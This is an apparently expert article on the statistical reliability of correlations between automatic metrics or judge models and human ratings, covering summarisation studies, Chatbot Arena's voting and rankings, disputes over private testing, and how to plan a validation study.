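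Resampling only the inputs, and not the systems, gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. Deutsch and colleagues point out that this means more of the uncertainty comes from the choice of systems than from the choice of inputs. A study that resamples only its prompts can therefore look much more precise than it is.

For the instance-level correlation, resampling both succeeded 88% to 93% of the time, while resampling only one succeeded 62% to 73% of the time. The Fisher interval succeeded every time, which means it was far too wide. It isn't designed for an average of many correlations.

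Resampling both produced wide intervals for individual metrics' correlations with human ratings. ROUGE-2, a long-established metric, counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. The interval for its system-level Kendall correlation ran from 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC and from −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval. On SummEval, ROUGE-2 might therefore put anywhere from less than a tenth to more than half of the pairs of systems in the wrong order. Deutsch and colleagues think the extremes are unlikely, and the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because resampling both seems too cautious for SummEval.

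Deutsch and colleagues also looked for a good way to test whether one metric agrees with people better than another. A *permutation test* randomly swaps the two metrics' scores for individual summaries and recalculates the difference between their correlations with human ratings, many times over. If the swaps often produce a difference as large as the real one, the data can't show which metric is better. In a simulation, they compared ROUGE-1, which counts single words, with a deliberately weakened version that saw only part of each summary. The permutation test detected the difference more often than a bootstrap did, and Williams' test, a standard choice in machine translation, almost never detected it. On the real data, only the metrics QAEval and BERTScore improved on ROUGE in several comparisons.

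### More automatic scores and more human ratings

Automatic scores take little effort to compute, so a researcher can collect them for every answer, including those that nobody has rated. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured how much this helps. The SummEval and REALSumm datasets have human ratings for 100 articles, drawn from a test collection of 11,490. The researchers calculated each system's automatic score from all 11,490 summaries and its human score from the 100 rated ones.

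Scoring more answers automatically cut the variance of the automatic scores by about 99% and made the metrics' rankings almost constant. When the researchers resampled only the articles, the confidence intervals for the correlations shrank by 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. The intervals shrank by only 14% and 12% when they resampled both articles and systems, and by 1% and 6% when they resampled only systems. Scoring more answers is still worth doing, but it doesn't make up for having too few systems. It also doesn't reduce the noise in the human ratings. Two human rankings based on different random draws of 100 articles had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.80 to 0.85.

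Deutsch and colleagues also found that new summarisation systems typically beat earlier ones by about half a ROUGE-1 point. On SummEval, 24 of the 120 pairs of systems were that close, and ROUGE-1 ranked the two systems in the same order as the human raters in about 13 of them.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, collected a larger set of ratings. They split each human-written summary into single facts, and crowd workers checked which of these facts each system's summary contained. The main set covers 12 systems and 500 news articles, with three people checking each summary.

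Liu, Fabbri and colleagues used this data to estimate the statistical power of human ratings to distinguish two systems. When the systems differed by one to two points on a version of ROUGE-1, power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and about 0.50 with 500. With the 50 to 100 articles typical of other studies, power reached 0.80 only for differences of more than five points. They also reviewed 55 summarisation papers from 2022. None of the 39 that included a human evaluation mentioned a power analysis.

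They then used all 190 pairs of 20 metrics to estimate the power to distinguish two metrics by their correlation with the human scores. Again, more rated articles raised the power, but metrics with similar correlations remained hard to tell apart. More articles also narrowed the confidence intervals for each metric, but the number of systems stayed at 12. ROUGE-1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the human scores, and the Fisher interval for that correlation with 12 systems is 0.54 to 0.91, regardless of how many articles people rated.

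When a study compares only a few systems, a single pair can noticeably change the correlation with human ratings. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues compared eight systems, which form 28 pairs, on a set of dialogue summaries. ROUGE-2 had a Kendall correlation of 1.00 and ROUGE-1 had 0.93, a difference of one pair. On another set with eight systems, ROUGE-2's correlation was only 0.64. Correlations from different studies are even harder to compare. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) finds that researchers validate metrics on different tasks, with different coefficients and significance tests, and against human ratings that vary in quality and quantity.

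### Forty thousand ratings of four systems

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) asked whether standard benchmarks can predict which chat models people prefer. They studied Meta's four Llama 2 Chat models, which have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A total of 2,104 paid annotators compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. The study included 11,291 single-turn comparisons and 2,081 comparisons of longer conversations. At least three people rated each comparison, giving more than 40,000 ratings.

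The prompts covered common uses such as factual questions, writing, code and recommendations. They included a question about how to make minestrone soup and a request for a friendlier version of a complaint about parking. The researchers averaged the ratings for 55 areas, categories and subcategories of use. They also collected each model's scores on 160 benchmarks, though these overlap a good deal. Many are single subjects from MMLU, and four are different ways of scoring the same set of school mathematics problems.

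Correlating every benchmark with every category of human ratings gives 8,800 correlations, each calculated across four systems. Most were strongly positive. The benchmarks with the highest average correlations included MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology and a word-sorting task. Human ratings for safety and for two categories of adversarial prompts, which are meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, correlated negatively with most benchmarks. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering were uncorrelated with most benchmarks.

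Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into unsafe answers, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor. They call the result for open question answering surprising because several of the benchmarks test that skill. With only four systems, this result could also be due to chance.

The correlations are strongly positive because the four models come from one family and differ mainly in size, and larger models generally do better. If people's ratings rise at every step from 7 to 70 billion parameters, any benchmark score that also rises at every step has a Spearman and a Kendall correlation of exactly 1 with those ratings, whatever the benchmark tests. Its Pearson correlation must be above one third and will usually be much higher.

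The study can't show whether a benchmark measures something that people value in an answer or simply rises with model size, because parameter count alone could also correlate strongly with human scores. If human scores rose by the same amount at each step from 7 to 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, their Pearson correlation with parameter count would be 0.95. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare models of similar size that differ in other ways, such as training data.

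Length can have a similar effect. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues asked people to read articles and then rate summaries of them from 12 systems. The systems' average ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the average length of their summaries, so a metric that only counted words would have seemed reliable. The ratings also had a correlation of 0.93 with those from people who hadn't seen the articles. When people instead rated how well each summary matched a human-written one, the correlation with length was −0.55, and these ratings had a correlation of −0.25 with the original ones. A developer who reads that a score correlates with human judgement therefore needs to know what people were asked to judge.

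### Why there were three dimensions

Schaeffer and colleagues also analyzed their table of 8,800 correlations using singular value decomposition, which finds how many independent patterns are needed to reproduce a table. They found three patterns and interpreted them as underlying factors in the models' performance, including a dominant general ability and a safety dimension.

Scores from four systems can vary in at most three dimensions after centering. Each benchmark supplies four scores, one per system. Pearson's formula subtracts their mean, so the resulting four numbers add up to zero and any three determine the fourth. Each benchmark and each human category is therefore a direction in a three-dimensional space, and the correlation between a benchmark and a category depends only on the angle between their directions. Random scores would also have given three dimensions. In general, N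 systems allow at most N − 1 dimensions.

The relative size of the three patterns is somewhat informative. Random numbers would make them about equally strong. A dominant first pattern means that most scores move together across the four models, which one would also expect of four sizes of the same model.

The researchers then tried to predict human scores from about 150 benchmark scores. They fitted a linear formula, with one weight per benchmark, to three of the four models and used it to predict the human scores of the fourth. They repeated this with each model left out in turn, and most predictions were close to the real scores. With only three models, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, so the predictions depend on which set the fitting method produces. They can still be good if nearly all scores rise with model size, because a score for the 13-billion-parameter model will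 then usually lie between those for the 7- and 34-billion models. It would be useful to compare these predictions with ones based on size alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues warn against over-interpreting the predictions, since the small sample and the assumption of linearity may limit how far they apply to other models. They also decline to rank the benchmarks by their weights. In their abstract, they make the bolder claim that automated metrics are "surprisingly reliable predictors of human preferences". The data support a narrower conclusion, that the larger models in this family did better on most benchmarks and with most people. That could help a developer choose between two sizes of one model, but it is very little help in choosing between two companies' models of similar quality.

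### Fifty tasks and one annotator

Other studies have plenty of items but too few raters. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, used judge models to rate test tasks for customer-service agents, checking, for example, whether the behaviour expected of the agent fits the company's policy. To validate the judges, a single annotator, who was one of the paper's authors, rated 50 tasks on three measures using the same criteria the judges were given.

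The Kendall correlations for three measures and three judge models ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, and all nine differed significantly from zero. With a sample of 50 tasks, the intervals are much narrower than with four systems, but still wide. The approximate Fisher interval is 0.14 to 0.48 for the lowest correlation and 0.55 to 0.76 for the highest. All nine correlations come from the same 50 tasks and one person's ratings, so they are much weaker evidence than nine separate studies would be.

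These intervals account for the choice of tasks but not the choice of annotator. With only one annotator, it is impossible to estimate how much a second would have disagreed. An author who helped define the measures may also interpret them in a way that is closer to the judges' instructions than a customer-service manager would. Koren and colleagues describe the ratings as independent evidence, but they are independent only in that a person made them rather than a language model.

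The choice of tasks may also have raised the correlations. The tasks came from five language models, ranging from GPT-5.4 to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, and the researchers pooled all 50 to calculate the correlations. They expected two of the models to be strong, two middling and one weak. If each model supplied ten tasks, and the annotator and the judge both rated every task from a higher tier above every task from a lower one, the Kendall correlation would be 0.65 even if they agreed no better than chance within each tier. Eight of the nine reported correlations are below that. The judges may therefore be good at spotting tasks by weak models but of little use to a developer who wants to find the bad tasks in a set from one strong model.

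### How spread and noise change a correlation

The same automatic score can have a high correlation in one study and a low one in another without becoming any less accurate. Suppose it equals each system's true score plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and the true scores have variance V. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, gives an approximation that amounts to

r² = V/(V + σ²)

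A wide spread of quality makes V large, so the errors matter less and the correlation rises. Noise in the human ratings lowers it. If the human scores have a standard error of ε, the correlation is multiplied by

√(V/(V + ε²))

The table applies these formulas to a judge model whose win rates are typically off by five percentage points. The human win rates come from 80 or 800 prompts with one rating each, so their standard errors are about 5.6 and 1.8 points.

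| Standard deviation of true win rates | Correlation with true win rates | With human ratings, 800 prompts | With human ratings, 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 10 points | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 5 points | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 2 points | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. A developer who reads about a correlation of 0.93 among very unequal systems could get 0.47 among similar ones with the same judge and the same number of prompts. This probably partly explains why agreement fell when Gao and colleagues looked only at closely matched systems. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a judge is bad. With 80 prompts and a spread of five points, even a judge that reproduced the true win rates exactly would have a correlation of only 0.67 with the human win rates.

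A researcher who knows the size of the rating noise can correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the second formula. In the third row, dividing 0.47 by 0.67 recovers the correlation of 0.71 with the true win rates. With few systems, though, the observed correlation and the estimate of V are both so uncertain that the corrected figure can be badly wrong, or even greater than 1.

The table also assumes that the judge's errors and the human errors are unrelated. If both rate responses to the same 80 prompts, and those prompts happen to suit one system, both will overrate it, and the correlation will be higher than the formulas predict.

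How researchers choose the answers to rate can also widen the spread. REALSumm deliberately picked summaries with a range of automatic scores, while SummEval picked them at random. Metrics generally had higher correlations with human ratings, and narrower confidence intervals, on REALSumm. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that mixing good and bad summaries made REALSumm's easier to score, and they consider SummEval closer to real use.

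Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, show the effect with current models. They had ten translation systems translate 5,624 lines of film and television dialogue, and a judge model checked each translation against a list of requirements such as tone and politeness. They then correlated the judge's results with four existing translation-quality metrics. Pooling all ten systems inflated the correlations, and within single systems, they were much weaker for the better systems.

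Depending on the metric, 10% to 12% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations ranked in the top quarter met at most 60% of the requirements, and 62% to 70% of those ranked in the bottom quarter met at least 90%. The metrics could detect gross failures, which were common only in the weaker systems. Part of the collapse must come from the smaller spread in quality, since most of a strong system's translations are good. The study compared the metrics with a judge model's checklist rather than human ratings, so it is better evidence about pooling than about human preferences.

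### How pooling can hide a task with no agreement

Differences between tasks can produce a correlation between automatic scores and human ratings, just as differences between systems can. Suppose people give systems A and B average scores of 8 and 7 for emails, and 3 and 4 for code. A judge model gives them 7 and 8 for emails, and 4 and 3 for code. The judge ranks the systems in the opposite order to people on both tasks, yet the Pearson correlation over the four pairs of scores is 0.88, because people and the judge both score emails higher than code.

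Viola constructs a similar case with three candidates and three tasks. Two automatic scores each correlate at 0.954 with the real results, but one ranks the best candidate first on two tasks and the other on none. Viola compares such scores to John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884, which were right 96.6% of the time. Critics pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

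Calculating the correlation from each system's overall average avoids this problem, since every system answers the same mix of tasks, but it can hide poor agreement on a single task. Suppose a set has ten equally weighted tasks, and a system's performance on one task is unrelated to its performance on the others. A judge that matches human ratings perfectly on nine tasks and gives random scores on the tenth has a system-level correlation of 0.90. If it reverses the human ratings on the tenth, the correlation is still 0.80. Real systems that are good at one task tend to be good at others, which raises the overall correlation further and makes the poor agreement harder to notice. Schaeffer and colleagues found high correlations when they grouped their human ratings most broadly, and found exceptions only in narrower groupings.

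Viola also calculates the most a developer could lose by relying on a reported correlation to choose a system for each task. This worst case covers all possible automatic scores, including ones designed to mislead, so real scores will usually do much better. With 15 or more systems, even if the correlation is 0.90 over all combinations of systems and tasks, the automatic score could still pick a system that fails completely on every task where another succeeds. AlpacaEval's developers reported a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena over 38 models. By Viola's calculation, a rank correlation of that size does not limit the possible loss with so many models.

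The Fisher interval for AlpacaEval's figure is narrow, from about 0.96 to 0.99. The two results are compatible because adding systems makes the correlation more certain but reduces the effect of each wrong choice on it. Viola therefore recommends publishing the full tables of human and automatic scores. A developer can use them to see which system had the highest automatic score on each task and how far its human rating fell below the best one. In the example with emails and code, the difference is one point on each task, which the correlation of 0.88 does not show.

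## Public votes as the human standard

AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 and the results for Arena-Hard both compare an automatic score with a single human ranking, from the voting site Chatbot Arena. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena, as it announced in January (Arena, 2026). How useful those correlations are depends on who votes on the site, what they ask and how the site counts their votes.

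### From a vote to a rating

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two models. Arena hides the models' names until the visitor has voted. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes don't count towards the ranking if the visitor already knew which models were answering.

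The voter wrote the prompt and knows what the answer is for, unlike a hired rater. But in the text arena only one person votes on each pair of answers, so the votes can't show how often two people would agree.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each system one number, R. The probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

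P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, A's rating should be about 70 points higher. If B wins 70% against C, the gap is about 147 points. Together, these gaps predict that A would beat C 78% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. This matters because Arena's 9,241,799 text votes on 427 models, as of 22 November 2026, average only about 100 for each of the 90,951 possible pairs.

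The prediction can be wrong. If C is good at the tasks A is bad at, C might win half of their direct comparisons, and no three ratings would fit all three results. The basic formula also doesn't account for ties, so an analyst has to drop them or count each as half a win. Treating "both are bad" as an ordinary tie discards the information that neither answer was good.

Gemini 4 Carbon led in November with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. By the formula, people would prefer Carbon's answer to Argon's 51% of the time. The model in 15th place was 34 points behind Carbon, which would win 55% of comparisons between the two. Detecting the seven-point gap with 90% power would take about 26,000 decided comparisons using direct votes alone. Votes against shared opponents help, but the differences between the leading models are still very small.

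Since November 2025, Arena has published a *rank spread* for each model, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. The spread can be wide in categories with few votes. In the French ranking in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the first-placed model had 179 votes, a rating of 1,503 ± 47 and a rank spread from 1 to 38. A benchmark developer who correlates scores with the plain ranks ignores this uncertainty.

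### Who votes and what they ask

In the June 2026 post *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 10 million visitors a month, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes in total. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some parts of the site have no voting, so this ratio doesn't measure how often people vote when they can. Still, people who vote may well differ from those who only chat.

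Arena's FAQ describes its users as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give each group's share. Without the voters' ages, countries and occupations, a developer can't reweight the votes to match a company's customers.

In November 2025, LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* put about 28% of Arena prompts in software and IT, 25% in writing and language, and 17% in the sciences. A language model assigned the categories, and a prompt could belong to several. A year later, Arena counted 3,086,586 votes in the software category, a third of the text total. In the 2025 ChatGPT data, programming made up 4.2% of messages. Arena's category is broader, since it covers any question about computing and not just requests for code, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

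Arena's model rankings differ by category. On 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was first in creative writing but eighth overall, and GPT-6.1 Sol was tied for tenth in software but outside the top 15 overall.

LMArena has also recalculated its ranking, giving equal weight to the eight largest occupational categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifth. On the 5.5% of prompts that a language model had tagged as expert-level, that Claude model came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth. Their confidence intervals overlapped in both rankings, so the order of the two models could be due to chance in either one.

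Some outside evidence supports the expert ranking. LMArena compared it with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and found the two largely consistent. But only five models could be compared, and LMArena didn't know which version of Claude Opus 4.1 GDPval had used. The two rankings disagree on one pair out of ten if it was the thinking version (a Kendall correlation of 0.8), and on three pairs if it wasn't (0.4). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the original paper on the site, reported good agreement between crowd and expert raters when the platform had 240,000 votes.

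The votes have changed too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since March the site has turned 10% of its chats with a single model into comparisons between two. Votes from these comparisons have counted since 12 May, and they involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. It now corrects for both biases.

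The voters may be changing as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses the votes on model versions that stay fixed for months, and concludes that users have become harder to please rather than that the models have become worse. A general rise in standards should largely cancel out of the ratings, because it applies to both answers in a comparison. It would matter to a developer who wants to know whether users will be satisfied, but the ratings don't measure that.

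### Prompt sets tested against the vote

Three sets from 2024 owe much of their reputation to a high correlation with this ranking.

Arena-Hard's developers grouped Chatbot Arena prompts by topic and had a language model check each prompt against seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy. They then took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for a total of 500. At launch, they reported a rank correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena over 20 leading models, and their later paper gives 0.986. The Fisher interval for 0.94 over 20 models runs from about 0.82 to 0.98, using the Spearman version, which is wider than the Pearson version.

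WildBench has 1,024 prompts from WildChat. Its developers used language models to remove requests that were too easy, then checked the rest by hand. A judge model compares answers using a checklist written for each prompt. The headline Pearson correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.98, but it covers only six top-ranked models, so the interval runs from 0.82 to nearly 1. The developers also compare the 0.95 correlation of WildBench's second measure with Arena-Hard's 0.91. With six models, the interval for 0.91 starts at 0.38, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about which set is better.

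MixEval matches each question in a set that people have asked on the web with the most similar question in existing benchmarks. The benchmark questions already have answer keys, so MixEval needs no judge of open-ended answers. It reports a correlation of 0.96 with model rankings based on public votes.

Hard technical requests, chatbot logs and questions with answer keys all give similar results. This may mean only that the models differ enough in general ability to be easy to rank.

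Arena-Hard's correlation is weaker evidence than the other two, because its prompts come from the same site as the human votes it is compared with. If Arena's visitors ask more programming questions than a company's customers do, Arena-Hard also has too many programming questions for that company, and this raises its correlation with Arena.

The filter adds another distortion, so Arena-Hard doesn't copy Arena's task mix either. LMArena reports that only about a third of Arena's prompts count as hard, which it defines as meeting at least six of the seven criteria, and that software makes up a larger share of hard prompts than of expert ones. A plain request to shorten an email would be unlikely to pass. Arena-Hard may still reproduce Arena's ranking, and its harder prompts probably separate strong models better. In samples with equal numbers of votes, LMArena found that the top 30 models were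 spread over 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard ones and 84 on expert ones.

Developers can also train on Arena's data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so it is "not representative of Chatbot Arena".

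That objection is fair, but a developer still can't assume that the correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena measured in 2024 applies to a model trained since. If training can double a model's Arena-Hard score without a similar gain on Arena, the correlation doesn't hold for models trained that way. If the model would gain on both, the correlation holds, but some of it reflects familiarity with one site's prompts.

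WildBench avoids part of this problem because its prompts came from a site other than Arena. But it used Arena's ranking for hard English prompts as its standard, so both the benchmark and the ranking favoured difficult prompts.

### Long answers and neat formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it's longer or better laid out. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced *style control*, which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula to account for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and list items. Fitting the formula to all the votes estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, and the adjusted ratings leave that advantage out.

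Suppose two models have the same adjusted rating, but one writes longer answers and the extra length is worth 20 points. Voters would choose the model with longer answers about 53% of the time. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

The adjustment is estimated from observed votes, not from an experiment that varies only length. A longer answer may win because it includes a step the shorter one left out, in which case style control removes credit for some real quality. It also doesn't correct for unmeasured features, such as flattery. Arena found that style affects votes differently for answers from search tools, and in August 2025 it went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings for those while it studied the issue.

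The unadjusted ranking is more relevant to a developer who will give customers the model's answers as they come, because their length is part of the product. The ranking adjusted for length is more useful to a developer who plans to instruct the model to be brief. It is also a harder test for validating a judge model, because a judge that simply scores long answers higher gets less credit for agreeing with voters who prefer them.

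### Private tests and unequal data

The most serious dispute about Arena began in April 2025. Singh and colleagues analysed two million comparisons involving 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

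The highest of many scores tends to be too high, partly because of luck. Suppose 27 identical versions of a model each get 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. The standard error of each rating is about 11 points, and the highest of the 27 ratings is on average about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. With 50 versions and 3,000 votes each, the same calculation gives 14 points. LMArena estimates 11 points for this second case and says the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

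Singh and colleagues had illustrated the effect with a much larger gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, describes it as 100 points from testing 20 models and objects that it depends entirely on an arbitrary choice of variance. Picking the best of 20 versions would gain that much only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 54 points. Chance alone wouldn't produce that much spread after thousands of votes, so voters would have to like some versions more than others. The company would then have found a version that really does better on Arena, which LMArena considers a good thing, though it might not be better for anyone else.

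Even 11 points matter at the top. In November 2026, they would have lifted the eighth model to third place.

Companies can tune a model for the votes, as Meta did with Llama 4. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version of Llama 4 Maverick is 11 points behind a ChatGPT-4o model from the same month in an example ranking from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. The version that Meta released to the public is 260th in the November 2026 ranking, 159 places below the same ChatGPT-4o model. The rankings use different votes, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. For several days, a developer who validated a judge model against the leaderboard could therefore have been using the rating of a model that the public couldn't get.

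The argument about unequal data is partly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because LMArena also counts models whose weights are public but whose training data or code isn't. Singh and colleagues put the share for those models at 29.7%, which brings the total for open models to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Neither side disputes that the site shows some models more often. An earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* gave the ten highest-rated models a sampling weight of 3, to make the site more pleasant to use.

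Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to votes on models that appear often. It says this keeps the scores unbiased however it samples the models. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the choice of opponents indeed doesn't bias the scores, but reweighting can't make up for some companies having received prompts and votes that others didn't.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped appearing, though the official list of retired models had only 47. A retired model keeps a rating based on the prompts visitors sent while it was active. If visitors later ask for more code, the formula still compares the retired model with newer ones as though they had all received the same mix of requests.

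Arena has accepted some of the criticism. It now keeps a public list of retired models and marks a rating as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. It hasn't adopted the main recommendation, to publish every score. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), still allows companies to test several unreleased versions, receive the results and conversation data privately, and withdraw a version. Companies must confirm in writing that a model listed before its release is identical to the one they will publish.

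Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. Its service for businesses and AI developers reached annualized revenue of $100 million within eight months. There is no sign here that money has changed a ranking. Arena publishes its code and some of its data, but not the full set of votes, so outsiders can check its method more easily than its rankings.

### How few votes separate the leaders

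In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues looked for the votes that most influenced Chatbot Arena's ranking. In their data of about 57,000 votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to change which model ranked first.

This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the two most damaging votes. Losing two at random would almost never matter. The result does show that the top two models were practically level, so "first place" didn't indicate which of them people preferred. The same arithmetic applies in 2026. If a model has 10,000 votes, mostly against opponents of similar strength, reversing 100 of them moves its rating by about seven points. Carbon led Argon by one point in the software category, and 14 or 15 reversed votes in 10,000 would erase that lead.

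Someone might also reverse votes on purpose. Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues, working with the site's developers, showed in 2025 that an attacker could identify which model wrote an answer with more than 95% accuracy, even though the names were hidden. In a simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. Arena has since removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also discards conversations in which the user tries to identify a model, which accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025.

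For a developer validating a prompt set, these attacks matter less than the small gaps between models. Whether the set ranks the top two models in the same order as Arena is no evidence of its quality, because their scores are too close. It makes more sense to count only the pairs that Arena's confidence intervals separate, as Gao and colleagues did.

### Other people, other rankings

More votes make a ranking more precise, but they don't make the voters more representative of a particular company's customers. Suppose 60% of people under 35 prefer system A to system B, but only 45% of older people do. If 70% of a site's voters are under 35, A will win about 55.5% of the votes, however many people vote. At a company where only 30% of customers are under 35, 49.5% would prefer A, so B is the better choice by a small margin.

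For the PRISM study, published in 2024, Hannah Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in or living in 75 countries and asked about their backgrounds and values. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, they saw answers from up to four models and scored each one. Some models ranked several places higher or lower among participants from a particular region than they did overall. The overall ranking also differed from Chatbot Arena's.

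Differences between the PRISM and Arena rankings could come from the prompts as much as from people's tastes. PRISM asked participants to spend two thirds of their conversations on values or controversial subjects, which are a small part of what people ask about on Arena. Comparing regions within PRISM avoids some of this problem, but participants chose their own questions, and people in different places asked about different things.

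A hundred participants held about 530 conversations, each with four of the 21 models, so a given model appeared only about 100 times. Rankings from a group of that size are noisy, and a shift of one or two places means little. The much larger study by Petrova and colleagues is better evidence that rankings differ between groups, at least by age.

A company could separate the two causes by having its own customers and outside raters judge the same answers to the same prompts. If both groups prefer the same system, the company has some reason to use outside raters, or a public ranking, for similar decisions. If they disagree, the company can't use a correlation with Arena, however high, to determine which system its customers would choose.

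## Planning a study with a limited number of human ratings

A company whose customers rate answers can also test whether an automatic score ranks chat systems as those customers would. Suppose it wants to claim that a judge model's ranking of the systems has a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 with the customers' ranking.

### How many systems the claim needs

The lower limit of the 95% Fisher interval has to reach 0.8. With the constants that Deutsch and colleagues give for Spearman correlations, an observed correlation of r requires

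n = 3 + (1.96 × √(1 + r²/2) / (arctanh r − arctanh 0.8))²

systems. For r = 0.90, the square root is 1.185, and the difference between the two arctanh values is 1.4722 − 1.0986 = 0.3736. The squared term is about 38.7, so the study needs 42 systems. For r = 0.95, the square root is 1.205 and the difference is 0.733. The squared term is then about 10.4, and 14 systems are enough.

The company doesn't know r in advance. If it expects 0.90 and tests 42 systems, the observed r will be below that about half the time. For an 80% chance of success, it must replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the number of systems to 82.

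Arena ranks more than 400 models, so finding 42 is feasible. They should be largely unrelated systems that the company might actually choose. The set should exclude weak old models because they would inflate the correlation.

### Prompts, raters and close pairs

The target use is the set of requests that the company's customers sent in, say, the past three months. The company sorts a random sample of them into ten tasks and draws 500 prompts by stratified sampling, with at least 25 per task. This minimum reduces precision only slightly. If the tasks make up 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2% of requests, the reweighted set gives about the same precision as 473 prompts drawn in exact proportion.

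Each system answers every prompt, and a customer compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline system of medium strength. One rating per answer is enough, because extra ratings are more useful on other prompts. If each person gives 100 ratings, the study needs 210 raters. The company should assign raters at random across systems and tasks, so that one person's taste doesn't help or hurt a particular system.

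The company can make the results easier to interpret in two ways. It can have two more customers rate each of 500 randomly chosen answers, which takes 1,000 ratings and shows how often customers agree with one another. It can also pick ten pairs of similar systems in advance, such as successive versions of one model, and have customers compare each pair's answers to all 500 prompts. This takes 5,000 ratings and, if there are no ties, gives 90% power to detect a margin of about 0.07 in each pair.

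If the judge model picks the same winner as the customers in nine of the ten pairs, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 60% to 98%. That rules out guessing, but the judge could still be getting one close decision in three wrong, or almost none.

### The full design and a cheaper one

The main part of the study needs 42 × 500 = 21,000 ratings. Lyu and colleagues reported three minutes per rating and pay of $16 an hour. At those rates, the 21,000 ratings take 1,050 hours and cost $16,800. The two additions bring the total to 27,000 ratings and $21,600.

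A cheaper design is to have customers rate only a random part of each system's answers. The table shows the observed correlation to expect if the judge's scores correlate at 0.95 with customers' true preferences and the systems' true win rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With fewer ratings per system, the human results are noisier, which lowers the observed correlation.

| Prompts rated per system | Ratings | Cost | Expected correlation | Lower limit at that value | Chance that the lower limit reaches 0.8 |
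|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21,000 | $16,800 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 81% |
| 250 | 10,500 | $8,400 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 57% |
| 100 | 4,200 | $3,360 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 12% |

The full design can support the original claim for systems and requests like those in the study. With 100 prompts per system, the company should plan to claim only a correlation of at least 0.7. A correlation that high would justify using the judge to discard weak candidates and having people choose among the rest.

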